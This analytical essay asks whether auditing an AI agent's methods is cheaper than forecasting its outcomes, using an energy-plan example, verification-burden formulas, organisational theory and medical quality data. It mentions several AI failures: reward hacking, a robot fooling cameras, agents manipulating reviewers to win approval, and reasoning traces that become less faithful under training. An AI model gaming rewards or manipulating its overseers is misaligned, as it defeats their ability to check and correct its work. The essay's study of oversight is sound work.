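# Whether an AI's methods are easier to audit than its outcomes are to predict

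## The claim and the proposal behind it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps. It reads information, writes out its reasoning, uses tools such as a browser or a company's own software, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anyone who gives an agent consequential work needs a way to check it. One family of safety proposals would restrict agents to methods that people already know and accept. These proposals assume that people can judge a method with less effort and more reliably than they can predict its effects on the world.

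Suppose a food distributor with two offices and a cold store asks an agent to cut its energy bill. The agent studies a year of meter readings and proposes a forty-step plan. Most steps are routine, such as comparing tariffs and replacing old lights. Step 12 moves the cold store's heaviest cooling to the night, when electricity is cheaper. Step 31 commits the firm to a three-year supply contract at a fixed price, and step 36 replaces the building's control software with a program the agent wrote. A reviewer has to approve or reject the plan before anything happens.

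She can read the forty steps and check whether each is sensible, is done for reasons she accepts, and uses means the firm allows. Or she can try to predict how far the bill will fall if the firm goes ahead, whether the fish will stay frozen through a hot August afternoon, and what the contract will cost if prices drop.

The *method* is the sequence of steps the agent takes to pursue the task, along with the reasons for them where known. The *outcome* is everything the plan changes in the world, including both the smaller bill and the thawed fish. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's run, in order: observations, written reasoning, actions and tool results. The written reasoning is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, and is the text a model writes while working towards an action or an answer. A *method audit* is a judgment, based on a plan or a trajectory, of whether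 the method was acceptable. An *outcome forecast* is a judgment, made before anyone carries out the plan, of what the plan will bring about.

Reading the meter after three months measures the outcome, rather than predicting it or auditing the method. It takes little effort, but it comes too late to save the fish. Much of the published argument about methods and outcomes concerns measured outcomes, and only part of it applies to forecasts.

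### Why hard optimisation produces strange plans

A reviewer would not normally worry that a human energy manager's plan was bizarre. The worry about AI comes from *Edge instantiation* (2016), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers agents that search hard for the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal. He argues that on many kinds of problem this solution lies at an extreme of the possible solutions, and people may not recognise it as what they asked for. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value. The distributor's goal includes the bill but not the temperature of the offices or the state of the stock, and the bill would be lowest if the firm switched everything off.

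Yudkowsky's example is Bill Hibbard's early suggestion that an AI might use pictures of smiling people to learn to make humans smile. An agent that maximizes the number of smiling faces will make each face as small as possible and fill space with microscopic ones. The problem comes from maximizing as well as from ambiguous wording. An agent that picked at random among everything that counts as a smile might pick a normal one, but an agent that picks the maximum will systematically pick a weird one.

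*Edge instantiation* shows how the obvious response, adding a rule, fails in several cases. An agent that must fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to do the flooding, moving less than 50 kilograms in the process. The owner then caps the score, giving 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, but the agent fills the cauldron repeatedly because this can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Even an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold may arrive at an extreme one if any stage of its thinking ranks candidate plans by a separate score.

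These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presents the problem as a hypothesis, saying it would be much less severe for less advanced agents. Milder, related problems do exist. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* examines reward hacking by reasoning models in coding environments, where the model earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

The argument suggests that forecasting outcomes would take a reviewer a lot of work. Checking the variables on her list isn't enough, because the damage tends to fall on a variable nobody listed. Yudkowsky adds that advanced agents search a larger space of solutions than people do, so it is unwise to trust anyone's attempt to imagine all the strategies in advance.

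### Conservative planning

One answer is to keep the agent away from the edges by having it stay close to what people have already approved. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others debated such problems, explains the idea with numbers. Somebody has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits 9 to the power of 999, which is unlike anything in the examples. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits far fewer numbers, and "all primes between 3 and 19" admits fewer still. A rule that admits only the four numbers already given would be useless, because it never permits anything new. A conservative concept is one that stays simple while admitting as few cases as possible.

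The page then gives the example of an AI asked to make a burrito. If the AI has seen five burritos and five other objects, it might learn the simplest rule that separates them, which need not exclude poison. Its trainers could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it bad, but the AI might still allow ricin. If they added ricin to the examples, it might still allow radioactive iodine. A conservative concept is meant to work without a list of every poison. The five good burritos happen not to be poisonous, so a sixth that closely resembles them probably won't be either.

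Conservative planning applies the same idea to the method as well as the result. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes it as making plans that resemble those people have already whitelisted, or that resemble chains of cause and effect already occurring in the environment. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would rather buy ingredients from a shop and cook them than build nanomachinery to assemble one, because people usually make burritos by shopping and cooking. The restriction can also back up other safeguards. Suppose an AI told to paint cars pink found a loophole in its limit on side effects and planned to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. Some step of that plan would involve taking stars apart, which would not go ahead automatically because nobody has approved it.

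An unfamiliar method is sometimes better, and the nanomachine may be the option with the fewest side effects. For such cases, Arbital proposes that the AI flag the unfamiliar step and ask the user to check it. In the distributor's plan, most of the forty steps would pass because energy managers do them every week, while step 36, the home-made control software, would go to the reviewer.

This saves her a great deal of reading, but the steps she still has to review are the ones without precedent. She can accept night cooling partly because other cold stores have tried it and kept their stock. There is no such record for software that nobody has run, so to approve step 36 she has to test it, understand it in detail, or forecast its effects after all.

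Arbital, the source of the proposal, says flagging would also have "the standard problems with user checking". Its *Task-directed AGI* names two: deciding which questions deserve the user's attention and not manipulating the user. The second problem could arise even with an energy plan. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* points out that if an AI's goal involves steps that pass through its users, then by default it has an incentive to optimise the users too. An agent that can proceed faster once its plan is approved will better achieve its goal with a reviewer who approves easily.

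In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano argued that a system that needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision will soon become impractical. If the human has to consult other AI systems to decide, and those systems need human decisions too, the effort can grow exponentially. He was also sceptical of conservatism itself, which he thought puts an agent at a significant disadvantage against one without the restriction. He preferred to have humans reject plans with huge side effects and let the AI learn from the rejections. That may well be the better research strategy, but humans still have to be able to predict a plan's side effects in order to reject it for them.

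The loophole problem may also remain under conservative planning, which was supposed to avoid it. Arbital concedes that a simple and conservative concept might still include some dangerous instances, and that strong enough optimisation would find them. A plan made entirely of familiar steps can be harmful because of how it combines them. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* therefore separately requires that the user be able to verify that the resulting plan is actually okay, whatever restrictions the AI works under.

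### The argument for supervising process

Conservative planning began as an idea about hypothetical, very powerful AI systems. A few years later, a similar preference for methods appeared in arguments about how to train real ones. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the fullest case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. At the other, training optimises the whole system at once for good final results, and nobody needs to understand the parts.

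According to the essay, people already trust a good deal of work because of its methods. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its builders used well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan, even though they had no earlier launches of similar telescopes to go by. The essay's worked example is a literature review on whether iron supplements help a particular person. Its stages are clarifying the question, searching for studies, dropping those with the wrong population or too high a risk of bias, and combining the rest. A reader can check each stage without knowing the true answer.

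The essay makes two main arguments. The first is that for many important tasks, such as policy decisions or forecasts over decades, gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", so a developer who can only train on outcomes cannot train for these tasks at all. The second is that AI systems can game outcome measures. People cannot write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they use a substitute measure, and a capable enough system will raise its score by corrupting a sensor or an institution if that is easier than doing the work. A commenter on Arbital's page on open subproblems relayed a small example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognise when a block had been put into a slot, and then to achieve that result. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it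 were in the slot, though it was far away.

Both arguments seem right about measured outcomes but apply less to forecasts. One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises on business decisions. In the process-based version, the AI imitates actions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight", after the supervisor has used AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. To do that, the supervisor has to consider what the actions are likely to lead to. So what Ought calls supervising process includes a good deal of outcome forecasting, and the essay does not show that the rest of the judgment is easier than the forecasting.

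It also requires that someone can break the long task into short ones that each make sense alone, which may not be possible. A commenter on the essay doubted that this helps as complexity grows. If he knew what outcome and environment a system had been optimised for, he thought he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program of thousands of lines written by people. He concluded that scarce human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. His view almost directly contradicts the assumption behind the proposal, and Ought gave no data that would settle the disagreement.

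Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took up the theme a year later in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which compares learning by trial and error with learning from a coach, who cares less about whether the pupil wins in practice than about whether the pupil's technique improves. It argues that if training rewards an AI only for how effective and comprehensible its processes are, experts will continue to understand the individual steps, because the steps "will have to be justified to humans". The AI would get no reward for succeeding in ways people couldn't understand, and human trainers could penalize any step in which the AI grabbed resources or deceived someone. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

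The same document has an analogy that points the other way. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, it says, while a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Anthropic uses this to explain why AI that surpasses human experts is dangerous, but it is also a description of a method audit that fails. And the novice does have one reliable judgment available, which is that the grandmaster will win. For the intended result, then, chess is a case where the forecast is the easier check. Chess has no side effects, though, and it was side effects that made the forecast look expensive in the first place. (Yudkowsky denies that people can do either check on a system far more capable than themselves.)

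### What developers have rewarded since

Since both arguments were made, the training of leading models has mostly gone the other way, toward rewarding outcomes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, as "relying heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning". In the pure form of this training, a model receives reward for a correct output however it got there. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so this is about as direct a public statement on frontier practice as there is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes training as, in effect, a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward final answer.

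The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for each kind of reward. In a simpler notation, for a run of $T$ reasoning steps, they come to

$$O = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a verifier accepts the final answer} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad P = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T$$

Here $O$ is the outcome reward and $P$ is the process reward. Each $s_t$ scores one step given the task and the earlier steps, so a person or model has to make $T$ judgments for the process reward but only one for the outcome reward. According to the survey, outcome rewards are easy to collect and scale wherever a verifier exists, while process rewards are harder to collect and easier to hack if the designer specifies them badly. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that the models that score the steps are also trained, and can be biased or miscalibrated.

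Process feedback has returned as a supplement to outcome rewards. A single reward at the end of a long run gives the same credit to useful and useless steps, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) attributes the recent interest in scoring individual tool calls to this weakness. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, each session earns one reward based on whether the agent solved the task. A separate annotator marks messages that contain a definite process error, which reduces the credit those messages get from a successful run without changing the session's reward. This training gives an agent some reason to avoid clumsy steps but little reason to prefer steps that a human reviewer would find familiar.

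Outcomes may not be easier to check than methods in every setting. A verifier for a maths answer or a piece of code measures a result after the fact, in a setting with almost no side effects, and the distributor's plan has no such verifier. Where outcomes are noisy or slow to arrive, researchers have returned to something like Ought's position. *Trade-R1* (2026) trains models for financial markets, where a good decision can lose money, so it checks whether the model's reasoning is based on the evidence the model retrieved and agrees with its final decision.

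The shift to outcome rewards affects what a method audit can examine. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such rewards alone do not ensure reasoning an outside reader can validate. It is also unclear whether developers should fix this by grading the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues allow that process supervision might make models reason in safer ways, but warn that it might also make the text a less faithful record of how the model decides. Redwood Research's later piece, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, treats exposing reasoning traces to the reward as a lapse by Anthropic. The coaching that Anthropic hoped for in 2023 was broader than grading the reasoning text, but it would have been hard to do without reading it.

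### The claim in its exact form

None of these arguments compares the two checks directly. A fair comparison must apply both to the same plan, since it proves little that the reviewer can audit a tariff change faster than she can forecast what new control software will do. The checks must also be equally reliable, meaning equally unlikely to pass a plan she should reject or reject one she should pass. Otherwise, a method audit could look easier just because she skimmed forty steps in ten minutes. The comparison must also count all the resources each check uses, including her own hours, the expert she calls in about the compressors and any AI model that helps her read. The claim is that, for the same plan, a method audit takes fewer resources than an outcome forecast to reach the same reliability.

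## How to compare the burden of two checks

Two real checks will almost never be equally reliable, so nobody can settle the claim just by timing them. One way round this is to put a price on each check's mistakes and add it to the cost of running the check. The total is the *verification burden*, which for an average plan comes to

$$B = c + p\,m\,A + (1-p)\,r\,R$$

Here $c$ is the burden of running the check, and $p$ is the share of plans that are bad, meaning the firm would reject them if it knew everything about them. The *false-acceptance rate* $m$ is the share of bad plans that pass, and $A$ is the burden of acting on a bad plan. The *false-rejection rate* $r$ is the share of good plans that fail, and $R$ is the burden of losing a good plan. All three burdens must be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

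The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of the energy agent's plans are bad, and the distributor loses 500 hours by acting on a bad plan and 10 hours by rejecting a good one. If the reviewer spends four hours auditing the method, she misses 20% of bad plans and rejects 10% of good ones. If she instead spends one hour on a rough forecast, she misses 50% of bad plans and rejects 20% of good ones.

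| | Running the check | False acceptances | False rejections | Burden per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method audit | 4 | 0.02 × 0.20 × 500 = 2.00 | 0.98 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.98 | 6.98 hours |
| Outcome forecast | 1 | 0.02 × 0.50 × 500 = 5.00 | 0.98 × 0.20 × 10 = 1.96 | 7.96 hours |

The audit takes four times as long as the other check, but its total burden is about an hour lower per plan. Both checks are also less of a burden than having no check. Accepting every plan unread would lose an average of 0.02 × 500 = 10 hours per plan, and rejecting every plan would lose 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 hours.

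*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a close relative of this formula for deciding when a person should review a field that software has read off a document. It compares review only with blind acceptance and has no term for false rejections. In the notation used here, its rule is that review pays when

$$p\,(1-m) > \frac{c}{A}$$

The left side is the share of all plans that are both bad and caught by the check. For the four-hour audit, this share is 1.6%, which exceeds the cost ratio of 0.8%, so the audit is worth doing.

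### Length and stakes

Now suppose the plan has four hundred steps instead of forty and the audit takes 40 hours, with the same error rates. The audit's burden rises to 42.98 hours. If the forecast still takes an hour, its burden stays at 7.96 hours, far below the audit's. Accepting every plan unread would also have a lower burden than the audit.

The comparison favors the forecast by assuming that a plan ten times as long takes no longer to forecast. It also favors the audit by assuming that reading time grows only in proportion to length, when it may grow faster. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI-driven discovery, allows for this possibility in its model of verification. Forty steps contain 780 pairs and four hundred contain 79,800, so a reviewer checking how steps combine could have about a hundred times as much to check.

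Next, raise the stakes. If a bad plan costs 50,000 hours, perhaps because the home-made control software can ruin the whole stock, the 40-hour audit has a burden of 240.98 hours and the forecast 502.96. The audit wins again. In general, with subscripts for audit and forecast, the audit has the lower burden when

$$c_a - c_f < pA\,(m_f - m_a) + (1-p)R\,(r_f - r_a)$$

The extra time an audit takes has to be less than the time lost to the mistakes it prevents. With the invented figures, the four-hour audit is the better choice if a bad plan would waste more than about 337 hours, and the 40-hour audit is the better choice above about 6,337. So we can't tell which check is easier without knowing how long the plan is and how much time a mistake would waste.

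In the high-stakes case, though, rejecting every plan still loses the firm only 9.8 hours, far fewer than either check does. The firm shouldn't risk ruin to save ten hours, so it shouldn't give the agent this job. The 40-hour audit is better than rejecting every plan only if a good plan saves more than about 272 hours.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the share of an agent's actions that people should review. If errors don't build on one another, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the burden of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If errors do build on one another, some review can be worthwhile even when the harm per action is below that burden. In the model, a reviewed action does no harm, which amounts to setting $m$ to zero, so the recommended amount of review would be the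 same for a careful reader as for a careless one.

### What the terms leave out

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) shows how comparing checks only by $c$ can mislead, even though hours are easy to count. In three user studies, people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of its steps and summaries, they missed small errors that mattered. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

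A faster audit still reduces the burden if the error rates stay the same. If the distributor's reviewer could finish her audit in two hours, her burden would fall from 6.98 to 4.98 hours. But if she also missed 40% of bad plans instead of 20%, the extra false acceptances would add back exactly the two hours she had saved. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on the economics of software agents, recommends cutting verification costs at a fixed reliability target, and warns that low costs can come from skipped tests and rubber-stamped reviews.

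It also matters who bears $A$. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that shallow review is rational, even for a reviewer who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Suppose the distributor loses 500 hours to a bad plan but the reviewer herself loses only 50. She would lose an average of one hour per plan by approving everything unread, but at least four by auditing, since the audit itself takes four hours. She would therefore have good reason to skim, even though the firm would want her to do the audit.

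Some models leave out most of $A$. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) works out when a user should pause to confirm what a multi-step agent has done, counting only the time spent. This suits work that the agent can redo, but would be a poor fit for the three-year supply contract. The paper leaves losses other than time, and mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, to future work.

The burden of a check may also depend on who is available to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that slow feedback and scarce expertise make verification more expensive while automation gets cheaper, which encourages firms to deploy unverified agents. The 40-hour audit in the low-stakes example shows how firms could do this without being reckless.

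$A$ may also differ between the two checks, because it should be the average harm from the bad plans that a particular check misses, and the two checks will tend to miss different ones. A method audit is likely to miss harmful combinations of familiar steps, while a forecast is likely to miss effects on something the forecaster didn't think of. A check that misses 20% of bad plans may be worse than one that misses 50% if the plans it misses are the most harmful ones.

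### Four checks instead of two

A reviewer can audit an agent's method or consider its outcome, and can do either before or after the agent acts. People arguing about process and outcome often switch between these four checks.

| Check | When | What the reviewer can use | A question for the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | Before | Proposed steps and stated reasons | Does the firm allow the agent to replace the control software? |
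| Forecasting the outcome | Before | The plan and knowledge of the world | Will the fish stay frozen in August? |
| Reading the trajectory | After | Steps taken, written reasoning and tool results | What did the agent do when a sensor failed? |
| Measuring the outcome | After | Bills, temperatures and stock | How far did the bill fall? |

Reading a trajectory after an irreversible act cannot replace a forecast, because by then the firm has already suffered the harm. To put this into the formula, let $u$ be the share of the harm that the firm can still undo when the reviewer finds a problem. The burden of a later audit is then

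$$B_{\text{after}} = c + pA\,[1 - u(1-m)] + (1-p)\,r\,R$$

The burden of the four-hour audit is 6.98 hours, as before, if the firm can undo everything ($u = 1$), and 14.98 hours if it can undo nothing. In the second case, even a reader who never missed anything would leave the full 10 hours of expected harm in place. With these figures, reading the trajectory afterwards has a lower burden than forecasting beforehand only when the firm can undo more than about 88% of the harm. A later audit can still be worthwhile when the harm can't be undone, because the firm may learn enough from it to make future plans less likely to be bad.

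*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends letting automated policies handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for those that are irreversible, novel or high-impact. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess an agent while it runs, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance and reviewing only the outputs misses errors. Someone who does this reads what the agent has done so far, but she still has to judge the next step before it happens to decide whether to allow it.

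Some popular comparisons of the four checks look unfair. Reading a plan beforehand should be compared with forecasting its effects beforehand, which doesn't take years, though the forecast may be badly wrong. People who say methods are easier to check because outcomes take years to arrive are instead comparing reading the plan with measuring its outcome afterwards. Others make the opposite mistake when they say outcomes are easier to check because a programmer can run a test suite in seconds. Running the tests measures an outcome, which is possible beforehand only if somebody can try the plan somewhere harmless.

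A trajectory contains some of its own results. If step 12 triggered a temperature alarm, the alarm is in the record, and a reader who rejects the run because of it is partly judging the outcome. Researchers who measure error rates on finished trajectories may therefore underestimate how often the same evaluators would misjudge plans.

### What organisations can observe

Managers have a similar choice between watching how people work and checking what they produce. According to William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the choice depends on whether the organisation understands how the work produces its results and whether it can measure those results.

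| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Process well understood** | Apollo moon programme: watch the work or measure the result | Tin-can plant: watch the work |
| **Process poorly understood** | Women's fashion boutique: measure the result | Research laboratory: neither works well |

In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write rules that make someone a successful fashion buyer, but the boutique owner can count how many dresses went unsold and how far she had to mark them down. The laboratory can use neither check, because it may take decades to appreciate a discovery. Ouchi thought such organisations rely instead on careful selection and long professional training that instils the right values. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to trust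 its training, which is what restricting agents to known methods was meant to avoid.

The Apollo programme is the closest case to a high-stakes agent. It could specify every step, and its result was unambiguous because the capsule either returned or didn't. Ouchi says an organisation that can check either methods or results will choose whichever costs less. Apollo had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step because even one failure would have been prohibitively costly. As in the 50,000-hour example, even a laborious method audit is the smaller burden when a failure would do enough harm.

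But his framework doesn't generally favour watching the work. In a parts company he studied, 22 people bought about 100,000 items from 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouses employed about 1,400 people. He attributed the difference to the market. A buyer could compare three or four bids without investigating how efficiently each supplier worked, whereas a warehouse foreman had to watch people. The headcounts are weak evidence, since most of the 1,400 were presumably moving boxes and managers made up a similar share of both groups, but a good price does save the buyer from having to inspect a factory.

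Ouchi's framework covers measured outputs, not forecasts, but it suggests that people who understand a process well enough to audit it with confidence can usually forecast its main result with little extra effort. A supervisor who knows that the right steps always produce proper cans can also predict the result of following them. A method audit saves effort because the inspector doesn't need this understanding herself. Once an engineer has worked out which steps produce good cans, a hundred inspectors can apply the list. Something like that list exists for night cooling, but not for the agent's new control software.

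### Heart attacks, treatments and deaths

Medicine has some of the best numbers on this question. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, asked how much data it would take to tell that one hospital treated heart attacks better than another, using either the share of patients who died or the share who received treatments known to save lives. They considered four kinds of treatment that randomised trials had shown to work, including aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs. They assumed that 30% of patients would die if a hospital used none of them, the worst rate in recent Scottish figures. From the trial results, they estimated that 14% would die if it used them all as fully as possible.

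They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients and 450 heart-attack admissions a year each. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and hospital B's death rate falls as it uses more of them. They asked how many patients each hospital must record before the difference is statistically significant.

| Death rates at A and B | Data needed if comparing deaths | Data needed if comparing treatments |
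|---|---|---|
| 30% and 21% | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital, under two weeks |
| 30% and 25% | 1,350 patients per hospital, 3 years | 27 patients per hospital |
| 30% and 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

In the middle row, comparing treatments takes a fiftieth as many patients as comparing deaths, mostly because the gap to detect is wider. A gap of five percentage points in deaths reflects a gap of 31 points in the use of treatments, since most patients survive without them and some die despite them. The sample needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap six times as wide takes only a few per cent as many patients to detect.

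The study measured outcomes and did not test forecasts. Both of its checks take place after treatment, so it compares something like reading trajectories with measuring results. It also compares hospitals over many patients, whereas the distributor's reviewer is checking a single plan.

The treatment records are informative only because of earlier outcome data. Randomised trials had already followed large numbers of patients to find out whether aspirin saved lives, and a hospital inspector could use the result without repeating them. Mant and Hicks say that monitoring a process is inappropriate without evidence that it leads to better outcomes. They add that it becomes unwieldy when many aspects of the process matter, and that their analysis leaves out things like the skill of the cardiac arrest team. The same trials also made forecasting easy. Mant and Hicks needed only a few lines of arithmetic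 to predict an outcome from a method, estimating that full use of the treatments would save 74 lives a year in a typical hospital.

Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) went further in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, calling outcomes "a blunt instrument for judging performance" and wanting to replace them. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) agrees that process measures are more sensitive, but notes that outcome measures can reflect every aspect of care, including those that nobody thought to record. The link between recorded process and deaths is also less dependable in practice than in a calculation. A systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates...*, found that the conclusions of studies using the same approach conflicted. One that used a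 checklist to review case notes found lower mortality in hospitals that followed recommended care more closely, and another found no such relation.

### Equal performance

So far the comparison has been between different checks on the same plan. But restricting an agent to known methods changes the plans it produces, and perhaps how good they are. Ivan Vendrov, the commenter who doubted Ought's case for supervising process, compared systems that perform equally well, which is an important condition. A small program with ten clear steps is easier to understand than a large neural network, but we learn little about process and outcome from comparing the two if the network can do far more. A program that matched the network might need thousands of parts.

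Ought's essay concedes that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any single metric, and that in vision and language, structured systems are much worse than the ones that replaced them. If people have to add parts to a structured system to match the performance of an end-to-end one, the comparison should include the work of auditing those parts.

Vendrov also argued that both kinds of system can fail catastrophically on inputs chosen to break them, but that it is probably easier to generate such inputs automatically for the machine-learning system, and so to guard against them. This seems plausible for failures that a computer can recognise, such as a misread image. Automatic generation helps less when the failure is a side effect that nobody has thought to look for, because the search needs some way to detect it.

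Researchers could at least test his condition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems that differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so systems that perform almost equally can need considerably different amounts of oversight. These two weren't chosen to represent process and outcome training, but a researcher could take the same measurement on a pair that was.

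If the restricted agent performs worse, the firm should add the shortfall to the burden of the method audit. In the original example, the audit's burden was 0.98 hours per plan lower than the forecast's. If keeping to familiar methods loses the distributor savings worth more than 0.98 hours on an average plan, it would do better to let the agent plan freely and rely on the forecast.

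## What makes a method legitimate or humanlike

Reviewers who audit a method can mean quite different things when they judge it acceptable. When the distributor's reviewer gets to step 12, the night cooling, she could look up whether cold stores commonly do this and whether the firm has allowed it before. Or she could work out how warm the store will get by late afternoon with the compressors running less, and whether the fish would spoil.

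A reviewer can judge a method's legitimacy in two ways. In a *conformity test*, she checks whether the method resembles methods already approved. This requires a record of approved methods and a way to judge resemblance, but it may take only a minute. In a *consequence test*, she judges whether the method's effects will be acceptable. This requires predicting outcomes, so if she applies it to every step, she does the same forecasting that the audit was meant to avoid.

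Many questions that seem to be about method are really consequence tests. "Is this step safe?" is one, and so is "Is this step sensible?" if "sensible" means sensible given what the step will probably lead to. Ought's business adviser, whose actions have to look good to a supervisor before their results are known, also faces a consequence test.

A firm can convert one test into the other by making a rule. Suppose the distributor's managers once thought hard about falling electricity prices and then banned energy contracts longer than two years. Step 31, the three-year contract, breaks this rule, so the reviewer can fail it without an opinion about prices. The managers made the forecast once, and she reuses it for every plan, though the work this saves her depends on how well the old forecast fits the new plan. Rule consequentialists in moral philosophy take the same approach, choosing rules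 by their consequences and then judging acts by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* traces the theory to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

Judging resemblance can also require more than comparing appearances. Arbital points out that two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisonous, so a conservative AI would have to compare the burritos themselves, not their images. Similarly, a plan to "update the control software" could mean installing the manufacturer's latest release or a program the agent has just written, so a reviewer has to check which program would be installed.

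### The argument from a track record

Someone who relies on conformity usually has an argument like this in mind:

1. Familiar methods have known track records, and the records are good.
2. This method is familiar.
3. So its effects will probably be like the earlier ones.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a familiar method will still have its usual effects in the conditions where the agent will use it.

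A record of approvals doesn't show that the approved methods worked, which is a problem for the first premise. The distributor may have signed off two hundred tariff changes without checking whether any of them saved money. Even a record of good results is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose 300 cold stores have tried night cooling and none has lost its stock. If each store had a 1% chance of losing it, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did, so a reviewer can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 1%. In the earlier high-stakes example, ruined stock lost the firm 50,000 hours, so a 1% risk is an expected loss of 500 hours. To rule out an expected loss above 10 hours with the same confidence, she would need about 15,000 stores with no losses. She would also need any store that lost its stock to report it, and a firm is unlikely to publish a case study about ruining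 its own stock.

The second premise requires a method to be familiar, but whether it is depends on how she describes it. She could accurately describe step 36 as "replace the control software", which is familiar because building managers do it every few years, or as "run a program that nobody has run before", which is unfamiliar.

Familiar plans can be more dangerous when an agent searches among them than when people choose them. Suppose 10,000 possible plans would pass as familiar, and ten of them are harmful. A plan drawn at random would be harmful one time in a thousand, and people choosing for ordinary reasons might have a similar track record. But the ten harmful plans may also be the ten that use the fewest resources, perhaps because each skimps on something nobody measures. An agent that looks for the familiar plan that uses the fewest resources will then pick a harmful one every time.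 People's track record with familiar plans is therefore not a reliable guide to how safe the agent's choices will be.

Arbital suggests that one defence might be to treat a plan as unfamiliar if it is the only familiar-looking one with the special property the agent was searching for. A plan far cheaper than the other 9,999 would then go to the reviewer. But Arbital also notes the difficulty that any plan the AI makes is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

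The agents themselves can make the unstated premise about conditions fail. Night cooling saves money because electricity is cheaper at night, when demand is low. If one popular model advised every cold store in a region to cool at night, the night price could rise until doing so saved nothing. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore warned that if everyone follows a proposed rule, this may destroy the conditions that made the rule useful. The chapter also contains an older version of the whole track-record argument.

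### Moore's case for following rules

Moore believed that a right action is one that produces the best available results. He still concluded that people should keep to certain established rules even when breaking one seems likely to turn out better.

Moore argued that we can never know that an action is our duty, because we would have to know all its effects throughout an infinite future, along with those of every alternative. At most, we can hope to say which of a few options will probably do more good in the near future. That tells us something about the total good only if later effects don't generally reverse the balance. Moore thought they probably don't, because the effects of an act seem to spread out into minor changes over a wide area. But he said this still had to be proved, and that without a proof we have no rational ground for calling one option even probably right.

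Moore then argues that if keeping a rule is best in the large majority of cases, it is probably best in any given case. A person who thinks he has found an exception is relying on poor knowledge of the effects, and he usually wants what he would get by breaking the rule. Moore accepts that there are real exceptions, but because "we can never know which those cases are", he concludes that we should never break the rule.

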